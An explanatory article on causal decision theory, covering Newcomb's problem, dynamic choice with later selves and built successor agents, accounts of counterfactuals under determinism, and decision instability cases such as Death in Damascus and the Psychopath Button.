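# Causal decision theory and agents that reason about their own successors

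## What does causal decision theory say, and what is a successor?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice which holds that an agent should choose the act it expects to cause the best results. The agent should give no weight to what an act would reveal about the world without changing it. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes, and they stated it for an agent that makes one choice at one moment. Real agents make many choices, and the results of an act often depend on what someone else or the agent itself does later. The later choice might be made by the same agent a year older, by the agent after its character has changed, or by a machine it has built to act for it. There is much less agreement about what CDT recommends to an agent that foresees such choices than about what it recommends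 in the two-box puzzle.

### Newcomb's problem

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Nozick presented the puzzle in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who first formulated it.

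| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that it pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. If the million is there, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. An act dominates another if it does better in every state, so taking both dominates taking one, and choosing the dominated act seems to give up $1,000 for no gain.

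Dominance reasoning can go wrong when the choice affects which outcome occurs. A student might argue that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. She forgets that studying makes passing more likely. But taking the second box cannot affect the forecast, which has already been made, so the causal decision theorist sees no such mistake in the dominance argument for taking it.

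The argument for taking one box is that people who do so win more money on average. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, a hundred people who take one box will collect about $90 million between them, and a hundred who take both will collect about $10.1 million. Causalists answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty could not have won the million, and would have got nothing if she had left the $1,000 behind. Many causalists add that becoming a one-boxer would be rational for anyone who could do it before the prediction. One-boxers are comparing people whose boxes were filled differently, while two-boxers are comparing the options of one person whose boxes have already been filled.

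Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers in its target group. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.03% of those who answered the Newcomb question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% favoured one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. (Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so the figures total more than 100%.) A further 714 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Among the 48 decision theorists counted in the forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The post's writer thinks these specialists are "astonishingly wrong". The specialists may favour two boxes because studying the causal arguments persuaded them, or only because people who already find those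 arguments persuasive go into decision theory.

### Two formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT), the main rival, holds that an act is worth what the agent could expect on learning that it performs the act. The two theories' formulas for an act's value differ in one term. Let A be an act, let K range over the states (ways the world may be that the present act cannot affect), and let V(A, K) be the value of doing A in state K.

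CDT: U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × V(A, K)

EDT: U(A) = Σ_K P(K given A) × V(A, K)

Take a predictor who is right 90% of the time whichever way the agent chooses, and count value in dollars. On the evidential formula, the probability of the million is 0.9 given one box and 0.1 given two:

- One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

So EDT favours taking one box by a wide margin, and it would still favour one box if the predictor were right only slightly more than 50.05% of the time.

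On the causal formula the agent uses its probability that the million is there, p, and keeps it the same for both acts:

- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected value exactly $1,000 higher than taking only the opaque box, whatever probability p the agent assigns to the opaque box containing $1,000,000. An agent already sure of taking both will set p at 0.1 and compare $100,000 with $101,000, while an undecided agent might set p at 0.5 and compare $500,000 with $501,000. The agent's guess about its own choice changes both totals but not the difference between them. In some other problems, the guess changes the difference too.

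Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal formula to David Lewis in a 1972 letter, and Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed it in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. In their version, the agent considers what would happen if it performed each act. Brian Skyrms (1980) and Lewis (1981) instead built the causal information into the states. Skyrms takes each state K to be a full specification of the relevant factors outside the agent's influence, while Lewis takes it to be a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. James Joyce (1999) proved a general representation theorem showing that an agent whose preferences meet certain constraints can be described as maximising expected utility, either causal or evidential depending on how one reads the probabilities. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, argues that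 all these theories rest on claims about what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. The theories differ over how to read such claims and how much they take to be determinate, but with enough shared assumptions they give the same verdicts.

One argument for the causal theory is Lewis's complaint that the evidential theory recommends "managing the news", or acting to get good news about matters beyond one's control. Yudkowsky's *Causal decision theories* gives the example of toxoplasma, a parasite that makes people enjoy stroking cats. Suppose that 20% of people who stroke a certain parasite-free kitten carry the parasite, compared with 10% of those who do not. An evidential agent may leave the kitten alone to avoid the bad news, even though stroking it infects nobody. Defenders of the evidential theory reply that a person who notices her urge to stroke the kitten already has the bad news,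 so the act adds none. This reply does not work for every Newcomb problem. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a predictor that is equally reliable however the agent deliberated, so an agent that attends to its own urges still learns something from its choice.

In Gallow's version, the agent takes one of two boxes, L or M, and M always contains $10 more than L. If the predictor forecast L, then L holds $100 and M holds $110. If it forecast M, then L is empty and M holds $10. With 90% reliability, EDT values L at $90 and M at $20. The agent is playing on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who can see inside the boxes and begs for M whatever he sees. The agent knows in advance that it would take M if it let him say what the boxes contain. So when the producers threaten to take $60 from Oliver unless the agent lets him speak, the agent keeps him quiet, because taking L and losing the $60 has an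 expected value of $30, compared with $20 for letting him speak and taking M.

Gallow finds this behaviour plainly irrational. A one-boxer can point to the same arithmetic, since Olivers whose agents refuse to listen end up with more money on average, even after the fine. Either way, the agent has paid to prevent a choice that its better-informed later self would have made. A theory needs an account of choices made over time to say when that is reasonable.

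### Trees, plans and three ways to choose

A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in order. At each branching point, the branches are either acts the agent can choose or events that can happen by chance, and each path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what to do at every point where the agent has a choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always intends to save for retirement but, as each opportunity to save approaches, prefers one more small indulgence. A simple decision tree with made-up numbers illustrates the problem. A worker expects a bonus in December. In January she can have her employer pay it into a pension, for a fee, or opt for cash. If she opts for cash, she can save it or spend it in December. By her January standards, saving the cash is worth 10, the pension is worth 8 after the fee, and spending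 the cash is worth 3. But in December she will prefer spending to saving.

"Opt for cash, then save it" is a plan. Strictly, a plan also says what the agent would do at points she does not expect to reach, so "choose the pension, but spend any cash that turns up" is another. The tree therefore has four plans but only three outcomes. Which outcome the worker gets depends on how she treats her plans.

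| Way of choosing | January | December | Worth in January's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Opts for cash | Spends it | 3 |
| Sophisticated | Chooses the pension | No choice left | 8 |
| Resolute | Opts for cash | Saves it | 10 |

A myopic chooser starts on the plan that looks best now without considering whether she will finish it. A sophisticated chooser reasons backward from the end of the decision tree. She predicts that she would spend the cash, so she rules out the branch on which she saves it and compares 8 for the pension with 3 for the cash. A resolute chooser takes the cash and saves it in December because that was her plan, even though she would prefer to spend it if she decided afresh.

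Resolute choice earns the most here, and the dispute is over whether it is rational in December. Critics say that the resolute worker then acts against her own preferences or has acquired a new preference for keeping to plans. Defenders say that the ability to carry out a good plan is part of being rational, and that the sophisticated worker ends up 2 units worse off because she lacks it. Sophistication lets her work around the conflict between the plan she would choose in advance and the acts she will choose when the time comes. It does not remove that conflict, so she still lacks dynamic consistency.

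CDT fits most naturally with sophisticated choice, because its formula evaluates the act now available and mentions no plans. Skyrms's version makes room for the later choice explicitly. It averages first over the things the act may influence, C, and then over the states:

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × Σ_C P(C given K and A) × V(A, C, K)

The December choice belongs in C. If the worker thinks she would save with probability s once she had the cash, then opting for cash is worth 10s + 3(1 − s), or 3 + 7s. This is more than the pension's 8 only if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. A worker who gives herself a 10% chance of saving values the cash at 3.7 and pays the fee. Gallow likewise notes that it may be rational to act now to stop an untrustworthy future self from choosing against one's present interests. The worker's trouble is explained by a change in her desires. Gallow's cases against causalists are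 harder because the agent keeps the same desires and remains rational throughout, but still ends up with less than another series of choices would have given it.

### Successors

The worker's calculation doesn't require that she make the December choice herself. She could leave the cash with her brother, write a program that manages her account, or spend the year training herself out of her taste for small luxuries and leave the choice to the person she becomes. In each case, she needs to know in January how likely it is that the money will be saved in December. A successor is whoever or whatever makes the later choice. The term covers a later self, a modified self and a newly built agent because the calculation represents each of them in the same way, as a probability of what will happen next.

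These successors differ in how much the present agent can affect that probability. An ordinary later self inherits the agent's memories and most of its desires, and the agent influences it through such things as fees, promises and the information it passes on. An agent that modifies itself can also change those desires, or the rule by which the successor chooses. An agent that builds its successor may be able to specify everything about it. The pension could even count as a very crude built agent that can only save.

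Some philosophers object to predicting one's own future conduct as one would a stranger's. They say that a person normally decides what she will do in December rather than forecasting it. This objection is strong for later selves, and it is the basis of the case for resolute choice, but it is much weaker for a program that will run after its author has left.

If the successor uses the same decision rule as its predecessor, the predecessor's model of the world has to include that rule. A worker who follows CDT in January and expects to follow it in December must work out what CDT recommends in December before she can tell what it recommends in January. Such an agent is self-referential because it is partly modelling its own way of choosing. This causes no problem in the bonus tree, because she can solve the December choice on its own and use the answer to solve the January one. The same method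 works for any tree that has a last choice and in which no earlier event depends on a forecast of a later one.

Suppose instead that in January a predictor forecasts what the worker will do in December and sets the December payoffs accordingly. Her best act in December then depends on what she believes about the forecast, which depends on what she expects herself to do, which in turn depends on which act she thinks is best.

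## What would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise?

An agent that compares two options takes at most one, so it has to work out the consequences of at least one act it never performs. The worker chooses the pension in January because of what she would have done with the cash in December. Philosophers call claims about what would have happened counterfactuals, and they have several accounts of what makes them true. These accounts agree about Newcomb's problem, but they give different answers, or none, when a later self's beliefs depend on the act or when the past and the laws of nature together determine what the agent will do.

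A version of Newcomb's problem with more causal detail makes the accounts easier to compare. Yesterday the predictor read the agent's character, which inclines it either towards one box or towards both, and filled the opaque box to match. The predictor reads character perfectly, but people act in character only nine times in ten. The agent thinks the two characters equally likely, so its probabilities are:

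| | Million there | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Takes both | 0.05 | 0.45 |

### Nearest worlds and the ban on backtracking

McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, sets out Robert Stalnaker's account. A function takes a supposition and a possible world, and returns the most similar world in which the supposition is true. "If A happened, B would happen" is true just when B holds in that most similar world. David Lewis's account is much the same but allows ties for nearest. Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT weights each outcome O by the probability of a counterfactual:

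U(A) = Σ_O P(if A were done, O would result) × V(O)

The answer then depends on what counts as similar. In an example of Frank Jackson's, Fred stands at the edge of a high roof with no net below, then comes down without jumping. One friend says that Fred would have died if he had jumped. Another says that Fred is not suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Both remarks sound true. The first friend changes what Fred does but still assumes there is no net. The second assumes Fred is as cautious as ever, and so changes the past to include a net, which is called backtracking.

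An agent can also backtrack in Newcomb's problem by reasoning, "If I took one box, I would probably have a one-boxer's character, and the million would be there." On this reading, the million has a probability of 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. The formula then gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, the same values as EDT. Causal decision theorists therefore bar backtracking. In the nearest world where the agent takes one box, yesterday is unchanged and the box holds whatever it actually holds. The million keeps its overall probability of 0.5 whichever choice the agent makes, so the values are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both.

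The ban has a better motive than getting the verdict causalists want. Lewis argued that only counterfactuals like the first friend's track what an event brings about. Fred would be foolish to rely on what the second friend says and jump.

The ban on backtracking cannot be total. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, borrows a case from Jonathan Bennett in which a dam bursts and sweeps cars off a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died. But if the past stayed exactly as it was until that moment, the cars would have had to vanish, and there would have been an inquiry into their disappearance. The nearest world without cars on the road therefore needs a short run-up in which the drivers turn off earlier. A predictor who worked yesterday is outside any such run-up, but one who scans the agent's brain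 half a second before the agent moves may not be.

Some facts about the future stay fixed as well. Suppose someone declines a bet on heads while a coin is in the air, and it lands heads. Most people agree that she would have won if she had accepted, but not that she would have won if someone had tossed a different coin. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, argues that these judgments differ because changing the coin would influence the toss and accepting the bet would not. So an agent thinking about its successor may hold the successor's luck fixed, as long as its own act doesn't affect the process that produces that luck.

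Kment also describes a case in which an agent can improve the world by pressing a button, but if she doesn't, Mary will press another with the same result. Pressing would cause the improvement, but nothing of value depends on whether the agent presses. An agent whose successor will do the job anyway is in the same position. Under a theory that counts causing good results in an act's favor, that agent should hurry to do the job first.

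### Imaging, fixed states and interventions

Imaging applies the nearest-world idea to probabilities. To suppose an act, the agent moves the probability of each world where it does something else to the nearest world where it performs the act. When it supposes taking one box, the 0.05 on "both boxes, million there" moves up a row in the table and joins the 0.45 there, for a total of 0.5. The 0.45 on "both boxes, empty" joins the 0.05 on "one box, empty". Conditioning, which EDT uses, discards the bottom row and rescales the top one, so the million has probability 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, illustrates the difference by noting that learning I own a Rolex is evidence that I am rich, but buying one makes me poorer.

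Skyrms's fixed states need no measure of similarity. Let each state K specify the agent's character and the contents of the box. Each of the two states has probability 0.5 whatever the agent does, so the values are again $500,000 and $501,000. The method's weakness is its use of P(C given K and A), which is undefined when K and A cannot both be true. The term is defined here because people sometimes act out of character. If character completely determined the act, the combination of a two-boxer's character and taking one box would have probability zero. *Causal decision theory and determinism* (Pruss, 2010) generalizes the problem. If a state includes everything causally upstream of the choice and determinism is true, each state rules out all the acts but one, and the sum that defines the theory makes no sense.

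Judea Pearl's method starts from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In this case character has one arrow to the contents of the box and another to the act. The joint probability is a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

P(character, contents, act) = P(character) × P(contents given character) × P(act given character)

To intervene on the act, written do(act), is to set it by hand. This removes the arrow from character to act, and with it the last factor:

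P(character, contents given do(act)) = P(character) × P(contents given character)

The general rule has the same form. For variables X₁ to Xₙ, an intervention that sets Xⱼ to xⱼ gives

P(x₁, …, xₙ given do(xⱼ)) = Π_{i≠j} P(xᵢ given the direct causes of Xᵢ)

for every combination of values that includes xⱼ, and zero for the rest. In the running case, the probability of the million after do(one box) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and do(both boxes) gives the same. Backtracking is impossible by construction, because the removed arrow was the only link between the act and yesterday. And since the factor for the act has gone, the calculation works even if character settles the act completely.

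In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern concedes that someone facing Newcomb's predictor has no reason to think of her own choice as an intervention. The predictor foresees the choices of people like her, and she has no grounds for thinking she is an exception. The causalist can answer that only an intervention is a genuine choice, and that advice about choosing should address cases where people really choose.

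Another difficulty arises when an agent knows something about the results of its choice. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* describes Fiona, who falls ill after eating lunch and dinner at two unconnected restaurants. If she learns that lunch was safe, she should suspect dinner. Because she knows the common effect, the two independent causes are evidence about each other. Now suppose that an agent has seen a record of what its successor will do, and that the successor's behavior depends on both the agent's present act and character. Given the record, even a choice made by intervention is evidence about the agent's character, and so about the contents of the opaque box.

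### What the later self would have believed

Unlike a box or a coin, a successor has beliefs and acts on them, so the agent must also ask what its successor would believe after an act that the agent does not perform. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz raises this question about a two-boxer who faces an almost infallible predictor. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Schwarz asks whether, if she had taken only the opaque box, she would have thought it was empty or had a million dollars in it.

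Schwarz thinks the answer is not obvious but finds the first one defensible. The two-boxer already knows that the box is empty, and when she imagines having taken only that box, she does not imagine being shocked by what she finds. He adds an odd argument, which supposes that she enjoys discovering she was badly wrong and that the pleasure is worth $2,000 to her. If taking one box would have convinced her that the million was there, then finding the box empty would have given her that pleasure. She would have done better than by taking both boxes, so she could not rationally take both.

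CDT's recommendation can depend on what the agent's later self would believe if the agent acted otherwise. Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, a dealer will pay $1,500 for the unopened opaque box to anyone who took only that box. The agent is nearly certain that it will take both boxes and that the opaque box is therefore empty. If its later self would still believe the box was empty after taking only that one, it would sell. Taking one box would then be worth about $1,500, against $1,000 for both, so CDT would recommend taking one. If its later self would instead expect a million dollars inside, it would refuse the dealer and open a box that is almost certainly empty, so CDT would recommend taking both.

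None of the accounts of counterfactuals settles this alone. They hold the agent's beliefs fixed up to the act, including its belief that the box is empty. Whether it keeps that belief afterwards depends on how it learns. If its only reason for thinking the box empty was that it expected to take both boxes, then seeing itself take one removes that reason, and ordinary updating favours the view that the box contains the million. An agent that regards the act as a slip the predictor missed will still believe the box is empty, and Schwarz's answer suits this agent better than the first.

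The same trouble affects backward induction, the method of solving a tree or a game by starting from its last choice. Suppose Ann and Bob take turns, and either can end the game by taking money. Ann can take $1, leaving Bob nothing. If she passes, Bob can take $2 and leave her nothing. If he passes, Ann can take $3 and leave him $1, or pass for a final split of $2 to her and $4 to him. On the last turn, Ann would take the $3 because she prefers it to $2. Bob therefore expects only $1 from passing, so he would take his $2. Ann would then get nothing by passing, so she should take her $1 at the start.

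But Bob only gets a turn if Ann has acted against this reasoning. After seeing that, he may doubt that she will follow it at the last turn. If he thinks the chance that she will pass again is more than one in three, he does better by passing, and then Ann gets at least $2 instead of $1. As Schwarz says, we cannot assume that a rational agent would act the same way at a choice point if it had made an irrational choice earlier.

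Sophisticated choice needs that assumption. The worker rejects the cash because her December self would spend it. But if she had the cash in December, she would have just seen herself do something her theory had ruled out. The temptation is probably strong enough to make it a good forecast that she would still spend the money, but that forecast depends on her psychology and doesn't follow from her rationality alone.

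### Bets on the past and on the laws

If the laws of nature are deterministic, they and the state of the world at any one time fix its state at all other times, so no possible world has the actual past, the actual laws and a different act. Lewis keeps the past and allows a small "miracle", a local breach of the actual laws shortly before the act. Cian Dorr instead keeps the laws and lets the past differ all the way back, though only in microscopic detail. Dorr objects to miracles using the example of Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a law that is in fact true. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, that law would have been false and Frank would have spent his career defending a mistake.

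Arif Ahmed used this puzzle to construct two bets as counterexamples to CDT. In the first, an agent is almost certain that a deterministic system of laws L is true. It must affirm or deny L, and gets $1 for being right. It should obviously affirm. Suppose L is true and the agent affirms it. If it had denied L, there would have been a miracle, L would have been false, and the denial would have won. Suppose instead that L is true and the agent denies it. If it had affirmed L, L would have been false and the affirmation would have lost. So whenever affirming would win, denying would win too, and denial is at least as likely to win. CDT therefore permits the agent to deny L despite being almost certain that L is true. If the agent gives any credence to L being false whatever it does, CDT requires it to deny L.

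In the second case, the agent must take one of two bets on a proposition H about the distant past. The bets differ only in their odds. H and L together entail that the agent takes the bet at poor odds, while not-H and L together entail that it takes the bet at good odds.

| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet at poor odds | $1 | −$10 |
| Bet at good odds | $10 | −$1 |

The bet at good odds leaves the agent $9 better off in either column, and the agent cannot influence the past, so CDT recommends it. Yet the agent is almost certain that it will win $1 if it takes the poor odds and lose $1 if it takes the good ones. Ahmed concludes that it should take the poor odds.

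Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (EDC, ch.5), accepts Ahmed's judgement about the laws but not about the past. He thinks the case about the past resembles Newcomb's problem, with H as the favourable prediction. He also suspects that the way the case is usually told biases readers. If a bookmaker settles the bet by watching what the agent does, the payoff depends on the act rather than the distant past, and CDT agrees with Ahmed. The case counts against CDT only if the ancient facts decide who wins. Schwarz has only a weak intuition about that version, and it favours CDT's answer.

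Elga (2021) proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no theory in a very wide family can accept CDT's verdict on the past and repair only its verdict on the laws, as a causalist might hope to do. These theories all evaluate an act by the expected value of the world on the supposition that the agent performs it. Conditioning, imaging and holding states fixed are different ways of supposing this.

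Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent thinks more likely than not. Let H now say that the state of the world in 1900 was such that, given D, the agent raises its hand today. The probabilities under each supposed act look like this:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose it raises its hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose it does not | 0 | d | e | f |

Two entries are zero because D and the past would then contradict the act. In one problem, the agent affirms D by raising its hand and denies D by keeping it down, and only being right matters. Affirming is better only if a is greater than d + f. In the other, a Newcomb problem, the agent gets a large prize if H is true and a small one for keeping its hand down. Keeping it down is better for every size of prize only if a + b is no greater than d. Since none of these numbers can be negative, the first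 condition makes a greater than d, which the second rules out. No way of supposing therefore satisfies both conditions.

Elga also proves that if supposing an act leaves the probabilities of H and D both unchanged, then the probability of D is at most one half. So an agent that is confident of D cannot hold fixed everything it believes to be outside its influence.

### The replies

Fusco objects that Elga's proof uses one set of probabilities for both problems. An agent that learns what the prizes are becomes more confident that it will take the act that wins them, and therefore more confident that the past led up to that act. By the time it acts, it has different probabilities in the two problems, but the contradiction arises only if they are the same. If the agent faces both problems at once, the prizes combine to form a new problem, in which it weighs the prize for affirming D against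 the small prize for keeping its hand down.

Elga's table raises a problem for this reply. If supposing an act does not change the probability of H, then a + b equals d. So a cannot be greater than d + f, however the agent's probabilities have shifted during deliberation, and affirming D is never strictly better. Fusco's agent must therefore let the past vary with the supposed act when it bets on the laws, despite being certain that it has no influence over the past. Fusco commits herself to very little about how supposing an act changes probabilities and holds that the practical question does not depend on this, but in the bet on the laws it does.

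On McNamara's view, which facts stay fixed depends on the context. When the question is whether L is a law, the nearest worlds match the actual world on that question, and the agent may affirm L. Elga had mentioned an approach of this kind, but doubted that anyone could say in general which facts stay fixed in a given decision, especially one that mixes the two bets.

Under Kment's revised decision rule, the agent holds fixed whatever its choice does not influence, including the laws, and evaluates each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. An agent certain that those facts settle its act should follow EDT, and one certain that they don't should follow CDT. For an agent that is unsure, an act's value is a weighted average of the two assessments. In the running Newcomb case, if w is the weight on the act being settled in advance, taking one box is worth 900,000w + 500,000(1 − w)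 and taking both is worth 101,000w + 501,000(1 − w). Taking one box is better when w is above 1/800, so under Kment's rule almost anyone with even a slight suspicion of determinism should take one box here.

In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow keeps both intuitive claims: had the agent acted otherwise, the laws would have held, and the beginning of the universe would have been the same. He avoids contradiction by denying that the two claims combine into a single claim about the laws and the beginning together. Each is true in its own causal model, and no admissible model contains both along with the act. CDT then gives sensible advice about a bet on either the laws or the beginning. Schwarz objects that CDT gives no advice about a single deal whose payoff depends on both, even though the agent should accept each part separately.

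*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) allows for impossible worlds, where the actual past and laws hold but the agent still acts otherwise. The nearest of these worlds have as few impossibilities as possible, all confined to the act itself. An agent that is 90% confident of L then assigns a 90% chance of winning to affirming L and a 10% chance to denying it. The drawback is that this approach needs a theory of similarity that covers contradictory worlds.

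James Joyce, by contrast, holds that if D is true the agent has no decision to make, since one of its apparent options is impossible, and so the agent should consider only the possibilities in which D is false. Schwarz now leans towards saying that there is no fact about what the agent should do in either of Ahmed's cases, because the supposition is undefined.

### A program that knows its own code

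People can always doubt that their acts are determined by the past, and some of the replies rely on that doubt. A program that knows its code, its input and the reliability of its hardware might have no such doubt, even if it has not yet worked out what it will do. Joyce's advice cannot guide this program, because the program gives no probability to the possibilities he tells it to consult. Skyrms's formula is undefined for every act except the one the program will perform. Kment's rule does give advice, but for this program it is the same as EDT.

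Dorr's microscopic changes to the past do not help much either. A human hand might rise or stay down because of differences too small for any predictor to notice, but engineers design digital computers so that such differences do not affect the output. For the program to do otherwise, its code or its input would have to be different, and a predictor reads both. Changing them to fit the act brings back the reasoning about character that causalists set out to exclude.

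For a program, a natural counterpart of Lewis's miracle is a hardware fault that flips one bit at the moment of output. Pearl's intervention likewise replaces the output and leaves the code alone. In either case, a successor running the same code would find in its records an act that the code does not produce. Anyone with a copy of the successor could run it on those records to find out what it would believe about the opaque box, without having to solve a puzzle about counterfactuals.

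The main example in *Can you control the past?* is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, played by two perfect deterministic software twins with identical inputs. An intervention on one twin's output leaves the other's unchanged, so causal decision theory (CDT) tells each to defect. *Can you control the past?* argues that each twin can in some sense control what the other does. Under functional decision theory, a rival to CDT, an agent considers changing the code's output everywhere the code runs, which requires counterfactuals about logic. Williamson and Sandgren's impossible worlds could be adapted to such an agent, but keeping impossibilities few and local does not clearly settle whether the second twin's output should change with the first.

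Fusco extends her reply to an agent that is certain of determinism. In her example, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it foresaw that the agent would go there, or $15 in Secaucus if it foresaw a trip to Secaucus. The agent is certain that one of the journeys has no chance of happening. Fusco argues that it can still deliberate as long as it gives both journeys some probability and can shift those probabilities by making up its mind. A program that has not finished calculating still gives each of its possible acts some probability, but one that can prove from its code which act it will perform does not. The five-and-ten problem, a puzzle about agents that reason from proofs about themselves, arises in the second case.

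## Can the agent predict its own choice while making it?

An agent that has not finished deliberating often has some idea of what it will do, and CDT's advice can depend on this guess. The difference in value between two acts, A and B, shows when:

U(A) − U(B) = Σ_K P(K) × [V(A, K) − V(B, K)]

In Newcomb's problem the term in brackets is the same in every state, so it doesn't matter how likely the agent thinks each state is. These probabilities do matter when A is better in one state and B in another. If the states are forecasts of the agent's own choice, the probabilities it assigns to them will depend on what it expects to choose.

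### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took their example from an old story, which *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces to the ninth century or earlier. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death there, because the appointment was always in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book that he wrote weeks ago using reliable predictions. The man knows this, and he will die only if the book names the city he is in.

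Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the predictions be 90% reliable. If the man thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability a, then the book names Aleppo with probability 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a. The values of the two acts are:

- Go to Aleppo: 0.9 − 0.8a
- Stay in Damascus: 0.1 + 0.8a

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.26 |
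| 95% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose he starts with a 20% probability of going to Aleppo. CDT favours Aleppo, so he decides to go, and that probability rises to 95%. Now the book probably names Aleppo, and CDT favours staying. He decides to stay, his probability of going falls to 5%, and CDT favours Aleppo again. Philosophers call this decision instability. EDT avoids it because it gives each city a value of 0.1 whatever the man expects to do. The Adversarial Offer, in which a seller puts money only in the boxes it forecasts the buyer will leave, has the same structure as Death in Damascus.

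In other problems the feedback runs the opposite way, and whatever the agent expects to do looks best. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* describes a pauper who must fight tomorrow. He has a 90% chance of surviving if he spends his savings on armour and a 10% chance if he doesn't. A generally accurate source of news from the future tells him he will survive, and he believes it. If he expects to buy the armour, he should think it is probably what will save him. If he expects not to, he should think he will live without it and that buying it would waste his money. With survival worth 10 and the savings worth 1, buying is better when he thinks he is more than 20% likely to buy.

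Gallow counts both kinds of sensitivity against CDT, since an act should not stop being permissible just because the agent chooses it. He still thinks CDT assesses the acts correctly. For example, someone who had read Death's book and saw a friend riding towards the city it named would know that the friend could save himself by turning round.

### The Psychopath Button

Andy Egan used the same feedback in 2007 to argue that CDT is false. In his best-known case, pressing a button would kill every psychopath. The agent would like this to happen unless it is a psychopath itself. It is confident that it isn't one, and also that only a psychopath would press the button. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, gives the outcomes these values:

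| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

An agent that thinks it has a 5% chance of being a psychopath values pressing at 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10, or 5, so CDT favours pressing. But if it presses, it is almost certainly a psychopath and about to die. Egan and the people he asked found pressing clearly irrational. He thinks nobody should choose an act that they confidently expect to cause a worse outcome than the alternative. He does not take the case to support EDT, which he thinks has fatal problems of its own, according to Neuteboom's *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?*

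Causalists have tried to explain the intuition without accepting it. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that risk aversion may account for some of it, and the presser does risk 90 to gain 10. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* defends CDT by appealing to what causalists already accept about Newcomb's problem, that the right act can be bad news. But a two-boxer is still glad of her choice once she has made it, while someone who has decided to press the button wishes she hadn't.

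Armendt replies that Egan stops the deliberation too early. He discusses another of Egan's cases, in which Mary is thinking of shooting a rival but knows that a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim. At first she thinks that she lacks the lesion, and CDT favours shooting. Once she inclines towards shooting, she has evidence that she would miss, and CDT favours not shooting. Egan's intuition matches this second verdict, but he contrasts it with the first, which rested on beliefs Mary no longer has. If she then becomes confident that she won't shoot, she again has reason to think that she would hit.

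### Ratifiable acts

One response is to require that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent is sure of choosing it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent sure of taking only one box believes the million is in it, but still expects to gain another $1,000 by taking the other box too.

Neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus, and neither pressing nor refraining is ratifiable in the Psychopath Button. An agent sure of pressing would do 90 better by refraining, and an agent sure of refraining would do 10 better by pressing. William Harper proposed adding randomised options. If the man decides to toss a fair coin, and Death can foresee the decision but not how the coin will land, then each city gives him an even chance of surviving and he has no reason to change his decision. But Weirich (1986)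 points out in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* that this doesn't help when randomising is impossible or heavily penalised. Harper regarded such cases as pathological, but Weirich thinks a complete theory should cover them.

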